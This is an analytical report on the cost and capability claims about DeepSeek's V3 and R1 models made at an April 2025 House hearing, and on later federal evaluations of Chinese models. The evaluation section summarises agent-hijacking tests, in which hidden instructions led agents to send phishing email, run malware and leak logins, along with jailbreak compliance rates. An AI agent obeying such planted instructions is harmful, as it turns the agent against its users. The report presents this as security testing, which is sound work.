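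*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reported that V3 performed about as well on standard tests as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared R1 with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition for American high-school students, against 79.2 per cent for o1, and the two were close on competitive programming. R1 trailed on graduate-level science questions (71.5 against 75.7 per cent) and short factual questions (30.1 against 47.0 per cent). DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. It also acknowledged that its training data might include reworded versions of older test questions.

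Outsiders could check the performance claims fairly quickly by downloading the models and running the tests themselves, but this could not verify the cost claim because finished models contain no record of what their developer spent.

*Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2025) reports that US stocks lost about $1 trillion in value one week after R1's launch, including $589 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia, and that some market watchers blamed R1. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* also attributes the selling to worry that cheaper systems would threaten Nvidia and other leaders. But DeepSeek had published V3's cost a month earlier, and its January paper on R1 gave no cost. So the fall in share prices followed a surge of attention more than new information about cost.

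Gregory Allen, a witness at the House Science subcommittee's 8 April hearing, wrote in his testimony that R1 drew that attention because it showed users its chain of reasoning, which people who used only free AI models had never seen, and because its Chinese origin made it news. He thought the coverage of R1 was "out of proportion to its technical achievements".

### The $5.576 million figure

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The company counted its computing in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour:

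- **Pre-training**, in which the model learns from a large body of text: 2,664,000 GPU-hours
- **Context extension**, which lets the model handle longer documents: 119,000 GPU-hours
- **Post-training**, which turns the base model into a usable assistant: 5,000 GPU-hours

These add up to 2,788,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek multiplied this total by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour to get $5.576 million. It did not report paying that hourly price.

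DeepSeek's arithmetic is sound, and the company was open about the total's limits. Immediately after giving the total, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that it excludes the cost of earlier research and of experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The total also omits salaries and chip purchases. Post-training is often listed among the omissions, including in Allen's testimony, but the table does include it, at about $10,000. The omission of R1 matters more. The V3 total excludes the cost of training R1 and of training an early R1-series model that was used in V3's post-training.

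DeepSeek did not publish a cost for R1 until September 2025, when *Nature* printed a revised, peer-reviewed version of the paper. *DeepSeek-R1* now reports 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 per GPU-hour. Of those hours, 101,000 went on a first experimental version called R1-Zero, 5,000 on creating training data and 41,000 on R1 itself. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that this is in addition to the roughly $6 million spent on the base model. The figure also excludes DeepSeek's preparatory experiments with a smaller model on another type of chip. Anyone who gave $5.6 million as R1's cost at the time of the April hearing was therefore quoting the cost of V3.

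DeepSeek's figure of 2.8 million GPU-hours for V3 is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from V3's published size that such a model should need about 2.5 million. The same method gives a cost of only $2.9 million, lower than DeepSeek's figure, because it assumes cheaper computing. Since the estimate relies on the model design in DeepSeek's own report, it shows that the company's figures are consistent with each other but cannot rule out that it used other chips or more of them.

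V3 also took far fewer GPU-hours to train than an American model counted in the same way. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours with the 30.84 million that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that performed no better. Meta used about eleven times as many hours, on superior H100 chips. DeepSeek's efficiency was real, even if the press exaggerated what its $5.576 million had paid for.

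### The $1.63 billion figure

The other cost figure that circulated in Washington was almost 300 times as large. *DeepSeek Debates*, a report that the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis published at the end of January 2025, estimates that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and another $944 million to run. Allen told Congress that the purchase cost was $1.63 billion.

This estimate is much harder to check than DeepSeek's. SemiAnalysis prefaces its count of DeepSeek's chips with "We believe", and Allen told the subcommittee that it relied on anonymous industry sources. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek Debates*, a summary of the same report, puts the servers at about $1.3 billion, so even people who accepted the estimate reported different figures.

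According to SemiAnalysis, High-Flyer and DeepSeek share the chips and use them for financial trading, answering users' questions, research and training. Dividing $1.63 billion by $5.576 million compares the price of all the machines with the cost of renting some of them for less than two months. If the sources were right, the larger figure does show that DeepSeek had substantial resources.

| Figure | Source | What it counts | What it leaves out |
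|---|---|---|---|
| $5.576 million | DeepSeek, December 2024 | Final training of V3 at an assumed rental price | Earlier experiments, salaries, purchase of chips |
| $294,000 | DeepSeek, September 2025 | Extra training that turned V3's base version into R1 | V3 itself, preparatory experiments |
| $1.63 billion | SemiAnalysis, January 2025, as Allen cited it | Servers that DeepSeek shares with High-Flyer | Running costs, other data-centre construction |
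| "Hundreds of millions or billions" | Allen, 8 April 2025 | Infrastructure and experiments behind the models | Allen gave no breakdown |

### How the witnesses answered the cost question

In Hendrix's transcript of the 8 April hearing, Brian Babin, the Republican chair of the full Science Committee, asked Thierer whether DeepSeek had really developed its models for just $5.6 million. Thierer replied that people believed so, that the company would not share the exact numbers and that there was no way to verify them. This was partly wrong, because DeepSeek had published the GPU-hours, the assumed price and the size of the cluster four months earlier. In his written statement, Thierer cited a Sky News story for the claim that DeepSeek's model competed with American ones at a lower cost. His attached essay mentions that the numbers were "debated", but he left that qualification out of his testimony.

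Allen asked to respond to the same question and gave the best answer the subcommittee heard. He compared DeepSeek's training run to the one successful clinical trial in a drug company's search for a medicine, where the company also has to pay for all the trials that fail. He said he believed the $5.6 million figure for the final run, but put the full cost of the infrastructure and experiments in the hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The analogy explains why $5.6 million is a poor measure of what it takes to build a company like DeepSeek. His estimate rested mainly on judgement and on the SemiAnalysis report.

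Later Mike Kennedy, a Republican from Utah, asked Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, what the low cost implied. Fist called the number cherry-picked. Kennedy interrupted to say sarcastically that it was shocking the Chinese Communist Party would not tell the truth about its spending. But DeepSeek had stated what its figure excluded. Journalists and politicians had presented the cost of the final training run as the cost of developing the model.

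Allen objected that it was unfair to compare DeepSeek's $5 million with the hundreds of millions of dollars that American firms need. A fair comparison would have required American companies to publish the cost of their own final training runs, and most had not. DeepSeek gave an itemised count of its computing, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said only that training a leading model cost "much more" than $100 million, according to CTV News.

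### The Sputnik comparison

Thierer told the subcommittee that his "worst fears" had come true with an "AI Sputnik moment", ten months after testifying to another committee that America was lucky not to face one. He listed the Chinese models that followed R1 within two months, from Alibaba, Tencent and the start-up Manus, and concluded that China had caught up. He relied on press coverage for their performance, and some of that coverage repeated the companies' own announcements.

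Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, also said that the country faced a Sputnik moment. The comparison was not limited to one party or policy. Thierer used it to argue for lighter regulation, while Stoyanovich used it to argue for public spending on research. Allen reminded members that America had answered the original Sputnik with the National Defense Education Act of 1958, which expanded the training of engineers. He thought the most impressive thing about DeepSeek was that its technical staff had neither worked for American companies nor studied at American universities.

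The most detailed objection to the Sputnik analogy came from Fist (2025), who called it "rhetorically powerful, but technically misleading" in *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*. He argued that Sputnik was a leap ahead of American capability, while V3 and R1 were catching up with it. Soviet rocket technology was secret, but Americans could download DeepSeek's models. The Soviet Union also built Sputnik with its own technology, whereas DeepSeek relied on Nvidia's chips and on the transformer, a model design from Google. In his spoken statement, Fist added that Soviet rockets of the time could lift 50 times as much as American ones, and that DeepSeek had no comparable advantage.

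Fist's distinctions are sound, but Darrell Issa used the analogy in a way that is compatible with them. He suggested that Sputnik, a small object that only beeped, mattered because it showed that a rival was right behind, and Fist agreed that this was fair. In this sense, the comparison is a claim about American complacency, which benchmarks cannot confirm or refute.

### How far behind was DeepSeek?

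Allen and Fist gave similar estimates of DeepSeek's capability lag. Allen judged DeepSeek's January 2025 models comparable to the best American models of summer 2024. In his spoken testimony, he said that V3, released in December, matched what American companies had achieved in mid-2024, a lag of about six months. Fist wrote that DeepSeek was about eight months behind, but told Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat from Virginia, that America was about six months ahead.

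Fist's written and spoken figures may differ because one counts from the end of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training and the other from its release, though he did not say whether this was the reason. He explains in a footnote that V3 performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had reportedly finished training about eight months before V3. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, about six months before V3 came out.

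A single estimate of DeepSeek's lag also hides variation between tasks. In DeepSeek's own results, V3 scored below an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on software engineering (42.0 against 50.8 per cent) and graduate science (59.1 against 65.0), but far above it on competition mathematics (39.2 against 16.0). R1 roughly equalled o1 on mathematics only four months after OpenAI first showed the public a preview of o1. Summer 2024 is therefore a fair date for V3, but it probably overstates how far R1 lagged on the kind of problem it was built to solve.

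These estimates changed as members repeated them. Fist had said that America led by six months in models and perhaps two years in hardware, referring to the best chips China could legally buy. Rich McCormick, a Republican from Georgia, later told the witnesses that they had put China "anywhere from six months to two years behind us". He had combined the separate estimates for models and hardware into one range, so the upper limit for China's lag in models became two years instead of six months. In reply, Thierer generally agreed with McCormick but warned that China was also doing original work.

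### Was V3 on the cost trend?

Fist's footnote also contains the hearing record's most specific argument about how surprising DeepSeek's efficiency was. He estimated that V3 cost about a tenth as much to train as equivalent American models developed eight months earlier. He noted that the cost of developing a model of a given ability falls about fourfold each year on average, and concluded that V3 "wasn't too far off" the trend.

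His own numbers don't support this. If costs fall fourfold in a year, they fall by a factor of 4^(8/12), or about 2.5, in eight months. A tenfold fall would take 12 × log 10 / log 4 months, or about 20. V3 was therefore roughly four times cheaper than the trend predicted, or about a year ahead of it. A tenfold fall in eight months would be normal only if costs fell about 32-fold every year.

The tenfold figure is uncertain. Anthropic has not published how much computing it used for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Fist relied on an outside estimate of 3.65 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. He calculated that this would take 20,000 H800 chips three months, and that V3 would take about 2,000 chips the same time. DeepSeek reported taking less than two months with about that many, so the method is only approximate. But the estimate for Claude would have to be about four times too high for V3 to fit the trend.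 An error of that size is possible, though Meta used eleven times as much computing for Llama as DeepSeek did for V3, which gives some independent reason to think the gap was large.

Fist supported the fourfold trend with studies of both better algorithms and better chips, but he compared the two models as if Anthropic and DeepSeek had used the same chip. Since better chips can't explain any of the difference he calculated, the right trend for comparison is probably slower than fourfold a year, which makes V3 look even more unusual.

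This matters because the footnote served as reassurance. Any competent company could have been expected to produce a model on the trend by late 2024. A model a year ahead of it suggests that DeepSeek had found real improvements, as Fist himself said when members asked. He told Kennedy that the efficiency was still very impressive and told Jim Baird, a Republican from Indiana, that American laboratories were adopting the techniques. No member asked about the footnote's arithmetic, which would have taken more than five minutes to discuss.

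### Chairman Obernolte's Google comparison

Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the hearing, said in his opening statement that an open-weight Google model reportedly achieved 98 per cent of R1's performance for 3 per cent of the cost. He took this as a sign that American ingenuity still led the way. Hendrix transcribes the model's name as "Gemini three", but Obernolte must have meant Gemma 3, which Google had announced four weeks earlier.

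*Introducing Gemma 3* (Farabet and Warkentin, 2025), Google's announcement of the model, includes a chart showing each model's score on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the estimated number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to run it. Gemma 3 scored 1338 and needed one chip, while R1 scored 1363 and needed an estimated 32. Gemma 3's score was therefore 98 per cent of R1's, and its chip count was 3 per cent of R1's.

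The 98 per cent figure is close to meaningless because Chatbot Arena uses Elo scores, a rating system from chess in which only the difference between two scores matters. Adding 1,000 points to every model would change no prediction about who wins, but it would raise Gemma 3's share of R1's score to almost 99 per cent. Even the lowest score on Google's chart, 1220, is 90 per cent of R1's. The difference between two scores predicts how often users would prefer one model to the other. R1's 25-point lead over Gemma 3 means that users would prefer R1 in about 54 per cent of comparisons, and its 143-point lead over the lowest-ranked model means that they would prefer it in about 70 per cent.

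Gemma 3 was nearly as popular as R1 with people who chatted with both, an achievement for a much smaller model. But R1 had become famous for its ability at mathematics, programming and science, which is different from popularity in conversation.

The 3 per cent measured the hardware needed to run a model, not the cost of training one. Obernolte used it to answer the claim that DeepSeek had matched American models at a lower cost, but the best-known version of that claim was about training. The figure is also a misleading measure of running costs. A large model needs many chips to hold it in memory, but a cluster of 32 can serve many users at once, so each answer does not cost 32 times as much. R1 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that store what a model has learned, but uses only 37 billion of them for each word fragment it produces, while Gemma 3 uses all of its 27 billion. R1 probably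 costs more per answer, partly because it writes out long chains of reasoning, but the chart does not show how much more.

Google's text does not include either percentage, and it is not clear where Obernolte found them. Press coverage had already changed what the numbers meant. United Nations University's *Gemma 3* correctly describes the 98 per cent as a share of R1's Elo score. Slashdot's *Google Claims Gemma 3 Reaches 98% of DeepSeek's Accuracy* calls the score accuracy in its headline, although the article, quoting the technology site ZDNet, gives the actual scores and adds that R1 was the better model. Obernolte spoke of performance instead of accuracy, and of cost instead of the number of chips.

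No witness corrected the chair, but members' opening statements are not testimony, and witnesses seldom use their time to dispute a chair's facts. No one questioned his description of R1 as the first non-American reasoning model either, although Alibaba had released a preview of its reasoning model QwQ-32B in November 2024, and the R1 paper used it for comparison.

### Why the figures reached Congress before independent checks

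When the subcommittee met 11 weeks after R1's release, members had DeepSeek's papers, the press coverage and the SemiAnalysis estimate, but no federal assessment of the models. CAISI published its measurements later in the year. Fist told the subcommittee that Washington's first reaction had relied on DeepSeek's own analysis rather than an independent one, even though the research was public and officials knew that the company used American chips.

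He blamed a lack of technical staff whose job was to look. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, normally writes standards and guidelines. Fist proposed giving it a team to analyse foreign models and chips before they made headlines. NIST was losing staff at the time. April McClain-Delaney, a Democrat whose Maryland district includes NIST's main campus, said it had fired more than 70 staff that year and later reinstated some.

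Stoyanovich gave another reason for outside testing, which is that developers train their models to do well on any benchmark that becomes popular, so its scores soon stop being informative. She also argued that a company selling a model should not be the one evaluating it. These concerns applied to Google's chart as much as to DeepSeek's tables. She considered DeepSeek at least as open as any American company because it published its design and training methods, though neither it nor its American rivals disclosed enough about their training data.

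That last gap affects the cost claims, because DeepSeek may have saved money by using work that OpenAI had paid for. Obernolte said that DeepSeek had reportedly distilled its models from the outputs of OpenAI's, and Allen told Kennedy that testing the downloadable versions could reveal this. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that V3's training text contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says that the company collected them from ordinary web pages and did not add them on purpose. Neither side gave Congress a way to measure how much those answers contributed.

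### The same figures and export controls

Witnesses drew opposite conclusions about export controls from DeepSeek's success. Thierer argued that America was "not going to bottle up all Chinese AI advances" with trade restrictions designed for an earlier era, and that it needed to innovate faster under fewer rules to win. Allen and Fist thought DeepSeek's success was a reason to strengthen the controls.

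Allen's argument depended on which chips DeepSeek had used. The Biden administration's October 2022 controls restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on its existing chips to get under the limits, and legally sold the resulting A800 and H800 in China. Former officials told Allen that the government had understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not close the loophole until October 2023. Between October 2022 and October 2023, Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion. V3 was therefore a product of the first, badly drafted version of the controls, and its success is little evidence of how well the later version works.

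This depends on DeepSeek having told the truth about its chips, and it had a reason to lie, because the H100 was never legal to export to China. Allen reported Chinese press claims that DeepSeek trained R1 on banned H100s, but he also cited the analyst Ben Thompson, who observed that many of DeepSeek's engineering improvements make sense only for chips with slow connections. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* supports Thompson's point by describing at length how the company overlapped communication between chips with their calculations so that neither delayed the other. Allen concluded that a company could train V3 entirely on H800s, but that this did not prove DeepSeek owned nothing else. Babin, by contrast, presented reports of banned chips as a troubling fact about DeepSeek in his opening statement.

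Allen and Fist also quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had said in an interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money. The remark is good evidence that the controls hurt DeepSeek. But Liang made it before V3's release, and it does not show how much better DeepSeek's models would have been without the controls. Allen was guessing when he claimed that the world's largest AI computing cluster might have been in China without them.

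The $5.576 million figure cannot settle the dispute, because it measures how much computing one model needed, not what DeepSeek would have built with more. Controls look futile if cheap training lets a company with few chips come close to the frontier, but they still protect a lead if American companies can apply the same techniques to far more chips, as Allen argued they could. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* treats V3 as proof that controls cannot completely stop a country from building models near the frontier, but neither Allen nor Fist had claimed that they could. Fist called controls the main, and perhaps the only, obstacle to China's reaching parity, and he wanted to stretch the two-year lead in hardware to five. Thierer disputed that controls could prevent Chinese progress, while Allen and Fist argued that they could delay it. They differed over whether a delay of some months was worth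 its cost, which the hearing did not estimate.

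## Government evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI, the government's AI testing body, published the first federal tests of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025, almost six months after the House Science subcommittee's hearing on the company. By September 2026 it had published at least five more evaluations, all on models from Chinese companies.

### How testing foreign models became a federal job

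The government analysts Fist proposed at the 8 April hearing would test models, predict what unreleased models could do, interpret foreign chip specifications, combine intelligence reports with information from American developers, and forecast the effects on national security, particularly in cyberattacks and biology. He compared American officials' surprise at DeepSeek with their surprise in 2023, when the Chinese company Huawei sold a phone with a more advanced Chinese-made chip than they had expected. He favored NIST as a host partly because of its flexible hiring rules and relatively high pay, and he mentioned the AI Safety Institute as a unit it could adapt. He worried about the age of federal technical staff as well as their number, since the people testing the best models were often in their twenties and the median federal scientist or engineer was over 45.

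Eight days later the House Select Committee on China published its own report, *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), with the support of both its Republican chair and its senior Democrat. The committee made four main charges:

- DeepSeek's app sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure linked to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company.
- The chatbot covertly shaped its answers to suit the Chinese Communist Party.
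- DeepSeek had very probably distilled American models unlawfully.
- The company appeared to rely on tens of thousands of Nvidia chips, some of which it may have obtained in breach of export controls.

The committee mostly compiled evidence that others had collected. OpenAI told it that DeepSeek employees had got around safeguards to extract the reasoning of OpenAI's models. This testimony is relevant, but OpenAI is a competitor with a grievance. The committee reported that DeepSeek altered or suppressed more than 85 per cent of its answers on subjects such as democracy, Taiwan and Hong Kong, but gave no comparable rate for American chatbots. It also did not test how capable the models were, how easily attackers could misuse them, or how they compared with American ones.

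The charge about data applies to DeepSeek's app and online service but not to its open-weight models, because a company that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines sends nothing to DeepSeek. CAISI later tested the downloaded models and not the app, so members who quoted the charge together with CAISI's results were citing evidence about different products.

When the AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June, NIST (2025) announced that the new centre would stay within NIST and be the AI industry's main government contact for testing and research. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* summarises a mandate that covers all three kinds of evidence witnesses brought to hearings. CAISI was to gather safety evidence by identifying AI capabilities that could threaten security through cyberattacks, biology or chemical weapons, and competitiveness evidence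 by assessing the state of international AI competition and the adoption of foreign systems. It was also to look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems, including hidden backdoors, a task that NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page still lists. Findings from this task are national-security evidence by definition, because it covers only adversaries' products.

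The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 added a direct order to research and publish evaluations of frontier models from China. The order, which appears in a passage about free speech, covers whether the models follow Communist Party talking points and censorship. CAISI read its two mandates together and tested much more than the models' adherence to the party line.

The agency's published evaluations changed after it was renamed. From before the renaming, NIST lists a model that the agency tested jointly with the British government's AI institute before the developer released it, and the models in that programme were American. The assessments of particular models that NIST lists since then cover systems from three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. CAISI continued to work with American developers, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*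 (2026) describes it as part of the administration's system for testing frontier models before deployment. But most of what the public learned from its tests of American models came from evaluations that used them as a baseline for Chinese ones.

CAISI has since moved closer to the White House. A September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October, Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. These closer ties make it more important to check the agency's findings against its data.

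### The evaluation of September 2025

CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and V3.1) against three models from OpenAI (GPT-5, the smaller GPT-5-mini and the open-weight gpt-oss) and one from Anthropic (Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some of them public and some built privately with universities and other agencies. It ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights rather than through the company's own service (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*).

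The results below come from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, and the name of the cheaper American model comes from Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

| Subject | DeepSeek model | American comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | V3.1 | Best US model | US model ahead on almost every benchmark |
| Cost | V3.1 | GPT-5-mini | US model 35 per cent cheaper on average |
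| Agent hijacking | R1-0528 | "U.S. frontier models" | DeepSeek 12 times as likely to obey the attacker |
| Jailbreaks | R1-0528 | "U.S. reference models" | DeepSeek answered 94 per cent of malicious requests, US models 8 per cent |
| Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek models | "U.S. reference models" | DeepSeek repeated four times as many |
| Adoption | DeepSeek models | None | Downloads up nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025 |

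The American comparison and the DeepSeek model both change from row to row. V3.1 was the most capable DeepSeek model and R1-0528 the most secure, so CAISI used DeepSeek's best model in each of the first four rows. That was fair to the company, but it means that no single DeepSeek model had all the weaknesses in the table at exactly the rates shown.

#### Capability

In December, CAISI published scores on eight benchmarks for DeepSeek's V3.1 and the four American models it had been compared with. GPT-5 alone beat V3.1 on all eight, so comparing V3.1 with the best of the four gave the American side little added advantage.

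| Benchmark (per cent correct) | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
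| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

GPT-5's lead ranged from less than one point on general knowledge to more than 33 on Cybench. NIST reported that the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks" in software engineering and cyber, which could mean a relative difference or a difference in percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software, Opus 4 solved 22 per cent more tasks than V3.1, but its score was only 12 percentage points higher. On the two cyber benchmarks the lead was at least 30 points, so the gap is large on either reading.

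V3.1 did better against gpt-oss, the only one of the four American models that anyone could download. It beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks and lost on the two cyber ones. It also beat Opus 4 on three. Because gpt-oss is a much smaller model, its losses to V3.1 don't reflect badly on OpenAI. But a business that wanted to run a model on its own computers could not choose GPT-5 or Opus 4, and of the two models it could choose, DeepSeek's was better for most kinds of work in the table.

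#### Cost

CAISI measured the cost of reaching a similar level of performance on 13 benchmarks and found that GPT-5-mini was 35 per cent cheaper than V3.1 on average. This is a better test than comparing advertised prices, since a model with a lower advertised price can cost more if it uses more words to reach an answer.

That supports the claim that one American model was cheaper. NIST's heading, that DeepSeek's models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models", generalizes from one model to several. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that CAISI acknowledged limits to the comparison, which paired V3.1 with a smaller American model. The pairing is still reasonable for buyers, who will use a smaller model if it does the same work. The result is also not evidence about training costs, which most of the argument in April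 was about.

#### Agent hijacking

CAISI tested for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in the emails, documents or web pages that an AI agent reads. In the simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details. Agents built on R1-0528 followed the hidden instructions 12 times as often as agents built on the American frontier models.

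NIST's announcement gives this ratio without the underlying rates. A ratio of 12 could mean 12 per cent against 1 per cent or 60 per cent against 5 per cent, a difference that would matter to someone deciding whether to use the model. The American average cannot have been above about 8 per cent, because 12 times anything higher would exceed 100. The announcement specifies "frontier" models here, which suggests that gpt-oss may have been left out, though it doesn't list the models.

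#### Jailbreaks

CAISI sent the models openly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of them, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models, the widest gap in the evaluation.

The 94 per cent figure for R1-0528 measures how often the model responded, not whether the response would have helped a criminal. CAISI measured both when it tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in 2026, and found that jailbreaks often made the model's answers less detailed. The figure is therefore good evidence that R1-0528's refusals were weak, but weaker evidence of how much harm its answers could have caused.

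#### Communist Party narratives

On a set of politically sensitive questions, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did, but CAISI's September announcement doesn't say how often either group repeated them. In December, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points when questioned in Chinese, about the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528, but with only 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had enlarged its question set before the December tests, so these percentages can't supply the rates missing from the September announcement. They do suggest that an English-speaking user would see far fewer of the party's talking points than a Chinese-speaking one.

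#### Adoption

The rise of nearly 1,000 per cent in downloads is measured from January 2025, when the figure was low because DeepSeek had only just become famous. NIST listed adoption among the areas where DeepSeek trailed, and CAISI's December figures support this. In the first month after each model's release, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads as R1 and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss, so gpt-oss had more than twice as many as R1.

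### The Commerce Secretary's statement

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the evaluation by saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

The first claim is defensible for GPT-5 on cyber tasks but overstated elsewhere. On MMLU-Pro the best American model led V3.1 by only 1.2 points, and the American open-weight model trailed V3.1 on most tests. The second claim is too broad for any evaluation of DeepSeek to support. CAISI had tested only one company's models, so its results provide no evidence about French or Canadian models and little about other Chinese ones. The Secretary used the word "dangerous", but CAISI wrote only that DeepSeek's shortcomings "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security. According to Daily Security Review, the researchers also cautioned that their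 findings were preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested.

Lutnick's statement was also the easiest part to use in a speech, and in April members of Congress had already cited a document's finding at a hearing without its qualifications.

### Objections to the security comparisons

CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from raw weights on its own servers, but users reach GPT-5 and Opus 4 through the companies' own services, where separate filters may screen requests and answers. Some of the gap between 94 and 8 per cent in CAISI's security results may therefore reflect how the companies deliver their models rather than how they trained them.

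CAISI explains its treatment of safety filters most clearly in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). In its security tests, it left the American companies' filters on because the public gets the models that way, and it added none to the Chinese models because someone hosting them would get none. It also warned that testing through the Chinese developers' own services might give different results, especially on security. This is the right comparison for a business choosing between an American service and a downloaded Chinese model, but it doesn't show whether Chinese companies train their models less carefully. The natural control for that question would be an American open-weight model tested in the same way. CAISI included one in its September 2025 evaluation, but the published summary averages the American models together.

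Anyone with a model's weights can remove its refusals altogether. CAISI concedes this in its GLM-5.2 report, where it treats its jailbreak results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse an open-weight model. The same is true of gpt-oss. The danger comes largely from publishing the weights, which American companies also do.

CAISI's mission also gives reason for suspicion, since the Commerce Department asks it both to advance American leadership and to judge America's rivals. Its private benchmarks make this harder to resolve because outsiders cannot rerun them, though keeping them private also prevents developers from training on the questions, a practice that worried Stoyanovich at the April hearing. CAISI has given some reasons to trust it. For DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026, it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to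 check that it was running the model properly. For GLM-5.2, it used a prompt that Z.ai recommended for mathematics, without which the scores would have been 5 to 10 per cent lower. The best reason is that it later published results that favoured Chinese models.

### From Kimi K2 Thinking to GLM-5.3

| Published | Model (company) | Capability | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | Best Chinese model at release, behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 on cyber and software tasks | Heavily censored in Chinese, lightly in English |
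| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Similar to GPT-5, about eight months behind | Cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Similar to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025 | Security mixed, better than other Chinese open-weight models |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Cyber only: ahead of GLM-5.2, well behind the newest US models | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks |
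| 17 September 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Cyber only: most capable open-weight model | |

CAISI became faster at evaluating models. Its first evaluation came more than eight months after R1's release, while its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking took five weeks and a narrower one of Kimi K3 took seven days. Each evaluation came after the model was announced, so none provided the forecasts Fist had asked for.

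Some of CAISI's summaries were harsher than its scores. It called Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly on cyber tasks, but Kimi scored 50.5 to DeepSeek's 36.7 on one of the two cyber benchmarks and matched it on the other.

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro reversed the cost finding of the previous September. CAISI (2026) compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that was neither much weaker on public benchmarks nor much more expensive per token (word fragment). V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks, ranging from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive.

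The prices explain part of this range. DeepSeek charged $1.74 for a million tokens of new input, more than twice OpenAI's $0.75. But it charged about a fifth of OpenAI's price for input the model had already processed, and 23 per cent less than OpenAI for output. Tasks in which the model rereads the same material many times would therefore tend to favour DeepSeek. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved and left out two benchmarks for technical reasons. Within those limits, the result contradicts NIST's September heading, which was outdated after May 2026.

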